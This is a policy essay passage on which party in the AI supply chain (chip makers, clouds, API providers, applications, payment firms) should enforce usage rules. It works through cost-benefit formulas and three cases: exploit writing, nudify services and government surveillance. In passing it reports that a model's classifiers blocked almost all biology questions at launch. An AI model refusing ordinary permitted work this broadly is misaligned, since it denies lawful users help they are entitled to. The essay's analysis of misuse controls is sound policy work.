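The answer to a later question can require reconsidering an earlier one. For example, a card network may have enough evidence against a shop and be hard to replace, but offer no appeal to the people who sell their work there. The network should then create an appeal process before it starts enforcing the rule, or another layer should enforce it instead.

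Four principles from engineering, economics and AI policy help answer these questions, although each has important exceptions.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses which part of a computer network should do a job such as checking for errors.

Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network may damage the file, but so may a faulty disk, a bug or a crash at either end. Even with a perfect network, the receiving computer would have to reread the saved file and calculate a checksum, a short number that almost always changes if the contents change. If it differs from the original file's checksum, the computers copy the file again. This check also catches the network's errors, so the network does not need to be perfect. Saltzer and colleagues concluded that when a job needs the application's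 knowledge, the lower levels can do only part of it.

An incomplete check can still be useful. If a network loses one message in 100, a file that takes 100 messages will arrive whole only about 37% of the time, so some checking inside the network saves many retries.

The argument favors enforcing AI rules in the application. A housing-advice company knows what its service is for, while the firm that rents out the chips may not. Saltzer and colleagues also identified two drawbacks of putting a function at a low level. Every application that shares the level bears the function's overhead, including those that don't need it, and the lower level may have too little information to do the job efficiently. Both drawbacks arise when a compute provider shuts down an application because of a few of its users.

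However, both computers in the example are set up to deliver the file intact, while a scammer who writes his own application controls one of the ends and wants the rule to fail. The 1984 paper treats a misbehaving user as a separate problem, for which a low-level control can make sense. For example, a network that encrypts everything can keep a user from deliberately sending out readable secrets, even without any information about that user.

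Clark and Blumenthal's *The end-to-end argument and application design* later revised the argument for an internet whose users often distrust each other, with spam filters among its examples. A filter on a mail server can compare messages sent to many people and recognize a mass mailing that would look ordinary to any one of them. An API provider that compares accounts has the same advantage over a single application.

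Clark and Blumenthal suggest replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", meaning that a function belongs wherever people can trust someone to perform it properly. Where that is depends on whose trust matters. A police force may trust only its own staff to monitor its use of AI, while the people it watches may trust only a court. For usage rules, the revised principle suggests that the enforcer should be a party that has the evidence and wants the rule to succeed.

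### The least-cost avoider

Many economists would assign responsibility for a harm to whoever can prevent it most cheaply, whom they call the least-cost avoider. The maker of a ladder, for example, can often make it safer for less than all its buyers would spend on protecting themselves.

Rosenzweig's *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider* (2024) applies the idea to harmful online content. He asks which firms know most about the risk, can avoid it most cheaply and would do the least damage to lawful speech. Web hosts are fairly good candidates because they deal directly with their customers. But they would have to build review systems from nothing, and a customer rejected by one host can choose from many others. Content delivery networks are poor candidates, in his view, because a site that loses one becomes slower but stays online.

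That may be true of a quiet site, but Kiwi Farms went offline when it lost protection against attacks. Rosenzweig himself considers security services such as Cloudflare promising enforcers, and Cloudflare sells both attack protection and content delivery, so the comparison has to be between services rather than companies. He acknowledges that nobody has the data to quantify it.

People also disagree about who the least-cost avoider is. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a user who relies on false medical advice from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company behind the application could have added a warning, the platform that spread the advice could have labeled it, and the user could have checked it. For deliberate misuse, Curl and Rozenshtein think the principle may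 point to the user, who chose to do harm, but they note that anonymous and foreign users are often out of the law's reach. Responsibility then passes to someone who can be made to prevent the harm, though at greater cost.

The choice also depends on how much it costs to find out what a customer is doing. The Laboratorium (2023), a blog on law and technology, describes an economic model in which a platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful. The platform can remove the item, leave it up or pay to investigate.

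The same reasoning applies to AI customers. Suppose a customer's work is worth $10 to society if it is lawful and does $1,000 of damage if it is not, and the firm sees a 2% chance of misuse. Continuing to serve the customer has an expected cost of $20 (2% of $1,000), while cutting the customer off has an expected cost of $9.80 (98% of $10). If an investigation costs $5 and always finds the truth, the firm should investigate. If the firm can't investigate, cutting the customer off costs less, even though 98% of such customers are innocent.

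An API provider that can read conversations should act before a compute provider that can only guess what they contain. A firm may also ignore the losses its enforcement causes other people. A payment company loses almost nothing when it drops a small shop, but the shop may have to close. A comparison of enforcers that leaves out the shop's loss may favor the one that does the most damage.

### Why upstream controls are blunter

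Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI supply chain into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and argue that controls become less precise further upstream. A chip maker that refuses to sell in a country restricts medical research there as much as weapons development, whereas the company behind an application can ban one use while allowing others. They conclude that upstream controls suit harms that are recognizable without much context, and that harms that depend on context are better handled downstream.

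They argue this from examples and did not measure it. Much of the experience with AI and cloud services fits their argument. For example, Google Cloud mistakenly suspended Railway, which also cut off Railway's customers.

A firm's distance from the user is only a rough guide to how much it knows. A distant firm can act precisely if it gets a reliable tip. Acting on evidence from outsiders, Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions of an Israeli ministry, and card networks closed the accounts of individual counterfeiters. In contrast, the classifiers on Fable 5 could read every request but still blocked almost all biology questions at launch.

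Curl and Rozenshtein point out that precision also requires someone to monitor individual uses, and that the small companies that build applications may lack the money or incentive to do so. A housing-advice startup can't employ a team to read its users' conversations. Its API provider may know less about tenants but be much better at spotting fraud.

### Weighing prevented misuse against lost use

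Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to weigh the misuse a control prevents against the lawful use it destroys. In slightly simplified form, their trade-off is:

(number of misuses ÷ number of lawful uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a lawful use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of lawful uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught lawful use)

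A result above 1 means that the control prevents more harm than it destroys value, before counting the cost of running it.

In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and the classifier blocks 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest. If a block removes all the harm or value of a request, the known parts of the formula multiply to about 0.0019. The control is therefore worthwhile only if an average harmful request does at least 526 times as much harm as an average lawful one does good.

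If the sanction is milder, so that a blocked user gets an answer from a slightly weaker model and loses only a tenth of the value, the harm needs to be only about 53 times as large. Reducing the loss from each mistake tenfold can therefore help as much as making mistakes ten times rarer.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to limit harm after misuse or punish it, because enforcers have more facts by then. They think restricting AI capabilities is justified when those measures are inadequate, the possible harm is large and the restriction can be well targeted. One of their examples is drug-discovery software. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting that had penalized toxicity, and within hours the software, running on an ordinary laptop, had listed over 40,000 toxic molecules. Some were predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. There is little hope of limiting the damage after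 a chemical attack, so Anderljung and Hazell would offer such software through an API that filters out the most toxic results, with an approval procedure for legitimate researchers.

The formula adds up everybody's losses, so a control can pass even if its errors fall repeatedly on the same few penetration testers. A result above 1 shows only that a control is better than doing nothing, and another layer might prevent the same harm with smaller losses. The number of misuses is usually unknown, so a decision-maker should check whether the conclusion would still hold if the true number were a tenth of the estimate.

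### How much misuse a block removes

A block helps less if the user can go elsewhere. If everyone who finds a substitute does as much harm as before, the overall reduction in misuse is:

share of misuse that passes through the provider × share of that misuse it stops × share of those stopped who find no substitute

Suppose 40% of a certain misuse passes through one provider, the provider stops 95% of that share, and 30% of the people it stops find no substitute. Misuse then falls by 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.114, or about 11%. All three figures are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for any AI service. The next table changes one figure at a time.

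| Changed assumption | Overall fall in misuse |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| The provider stops 99% instead of 95% | 12% |
| 80% of the misuse passes through the provider | 23% |
| 60% of those stopped find no substitute | 23% |
| 90% find no substitute, as might happen just after a big advance | 34% |
| 10% find no substitute, as might happen once open models catch up | 4% |

A provider that already stops 95% of attempts to break a rule gains almost nothing from a better classifier. The provider would do more good by persuading other providers to adopt the rule or by making its model harder to get from resellers.

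The fall from 34% to 4% happens over time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period before widely available models catch up with the strongest ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. The formula leaves out this benefit. If companies use the months to fix flaws in their software, even a temporary block can prevent attacks that would have come after it stopped working.

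Substitutes can also be better or worse than the original. If the 70% who move do 80% as much harm with a weaker model, total harm falls by about 17% instead of 11%. If they do 50% more harm, perhaps because they join a group of more determined offenders, total harm rises by about 2%. This is plausible, since some members of a banned Reddit community became more toxic after moving to their own site.

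Anderljung and Hazell's formula should also account for displacement, because blocking misuse prevents less harm when users find a substitute. In the example with the weaker fallback model, harm had to be 53 times as large as the value of lawful use for a restriction to be warranted. If 70% of blocked users find a substitute, that ratio rises to about 175.

### What a second layer adds

Two layers can catch more attempts to break a rule than one layer can, provided they don't miss the same attempts. If one layer misses 5% of attempts, the other misses 40%, and the misses are independent, then 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of attempts get past both.

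If both layers share a weakness that lets 3% of attempts through, at least 3% will succeed, however good the layers are otherwise. For instance, both may trust a security firm's account after a thief has taken it over. If the layers' remaining misses are independent, the total is about 3.8%, almost twice the first estimate. A third layer that trusts the same account would not bring the total below 3%, but one that relies on different evidence, such as a report from the victim, might.

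False positives can add up as well. If one layer wrongly blocks 0.5% of lawful requests and the other 1%, and either can act alone, they wrongly block about 1.5% between them. If both must agree before either acts, and their errors are independent, wrongful blocks fall to 0.005%, but the layers stop only 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of misuse. Letting either layer act suits a mild sanction such as a refusal, but requiring agreement is better for a ban, which does more damage when it is wrong.

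Each firm may also do less because it expects another to do the work. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT that checked data as it traveled from one gateway computer to the next, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, where nothing checked it. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts. A cloud company and an AI developer could make the same mistake if each assumes the other reviews suspicious accounts. Their contract should specify who reviews them.

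### No exploit writing on a hosted frontier model

Suppose a developer wants to keep people from using its strongest model to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. A classifier can often detect such a request but can't check whether the user has permission to attack the target system.

The API provider should therefore be the main enforcer. It can block requests to write exploits by default, send them to a weaker model, and make exceptions for customers whose identity and work it has checked. Trained refusals are the backup. They should continue to cover requests that no customer may make, such as help with extortion, so that the model refuses them even if someone steals a vetted account.

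A blocked attacker can turn to a reseller or wait some months for an open-weight model to catch up. The provider should use that time to give defenders early access.

A security professional who is blocked by mistake needs a quick way to apply for vetted access. If the provider rejects the application, it should give a reason and let a different person review the decision. The provider should always tell users when it blocks them, but it does not have to explain exactly how its detection works. Anderljung and Hazell compare such details to the locations of speed cameras, which work less well when drivers know where they are. Because vetting also gives the provider power over who can compete in the security business, it should publish how many small and large firms it accepts.

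The rule is failing if a model that anyone can download will write most of the exploits the hosted model refuses. The provider can check this by regularly trying a sample of blocked requests on the best open models. Once most of those requests succeed, the block mainly hinders people who obey the rules, and the provider should limit it to work that open models still can't do.

### No sexual deepfakes from open weights

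Suppliers can rarely tell whether the person in an image consented. But a nudify service usually advertises what it does, so a supplier can identify the service without seeing any images.

Payment firms should be the main enforcers against these services, and app stores should do the same for purchases made through them. The services need income, their card accounts are hard to replace, and investigators can trace those accounts through test purchases. Enforcers should cut off payments only to services that clearly exist to undress people in images. Anderljung and Hazell name DeepNude as an example of a capability that should not exist. An image editor with many lawful uses calls for a narrower response, such as requiring its operator to block this one function.

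This will not stop someone who makes images on a home computer and pays nobody. The backup should be the websites where people post the images, because the person shown can tell them she did not consent. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove such images after a complaint, as Curl and Rozenshtein note. A website cannot remove an image that its maker keeps private or sends directly to classmates, so schools, the police and the courts have to handle those cases. Model hosts can help by removing models built for this purpose, although they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

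The greatest danger of enforcing a rule through payment firms is error, since they have often dropped lawful adult businesses. Except in obvious cases, a merchant should be able to appeal to a person at the payment firm before losing service. An artist whose work a shop removes under pressure from a payment firm should have the same right, despite having no contract with that firm. The DSA doesn't require either kind of appeal. Officials or campaigners could also try to extend the list to lawful pornography. A public definition of the forbidden service, such as the one in the EU's new ban, would make that harder.

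Total visits to nudify services are a better measure of success than visits to the closed sites. Cutting off payments is failing if that total stays level while operators reappear under new merchant names. It is also failing if successful appeals show that many of the businesses cut off were lawful.

### No mass surveillance by a government customer

Most of the evidence that separates mass surveillance from a lawful search is inside the agency, and its suppliers may never see it.

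The company that runs the model for the agency, either a cloud company or an API provider, is still the supplier best placed to enforce the rule. It has records of storage and use, and it can suspend a single project. But its contract has to give it access to better evidence. The agency should state the purpose of each project and keep separate projects under separate subscriptions. Security-cleared auditors should be able to check those statements, and employees should have a safe way to report a breach. Without access to this evidence, a developer cannot monitor compliance with its ban, as was the case for Anthropic with the Pentagon.

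The backup has to be a law that courts and legislators can enforce against the agency. A usage rule can keep one company from taking part in mass surveillance, but a government that loses one supplier can hire another, as the Pentagon did. Only a law can forbid the agency to carry out the surveillance, whichever supplier it uses.

An agency accused of a breach should get the evidence in writing and be able to take the dispute to a court that can examine classified material. But a long notice period gives the agency time to move its data, as the Israeli unit did before Microsoft acted. The supplier could therefore suspend new processing for the disputed project during the case and leave the agency's other work alone. People under surveillance usually don't know it, so they can't appeal to the supplier, which is another reason not to leave the matter to a contract.

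A supplier might misuse this power to interfere with a lawful operation, and a government might punish a company for enforcing the rule. Publishing the restrictions, though not the operations, would let outsiders judge whether either side had broken the agreement.

The clearest sign of failure is that the supplier learns of suspected breaches only from journalists, never from its own audits. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight. A supplier that cannot get audit rights should therefore turn down the contract or admit publicly that it cannot check how the government uses its model.
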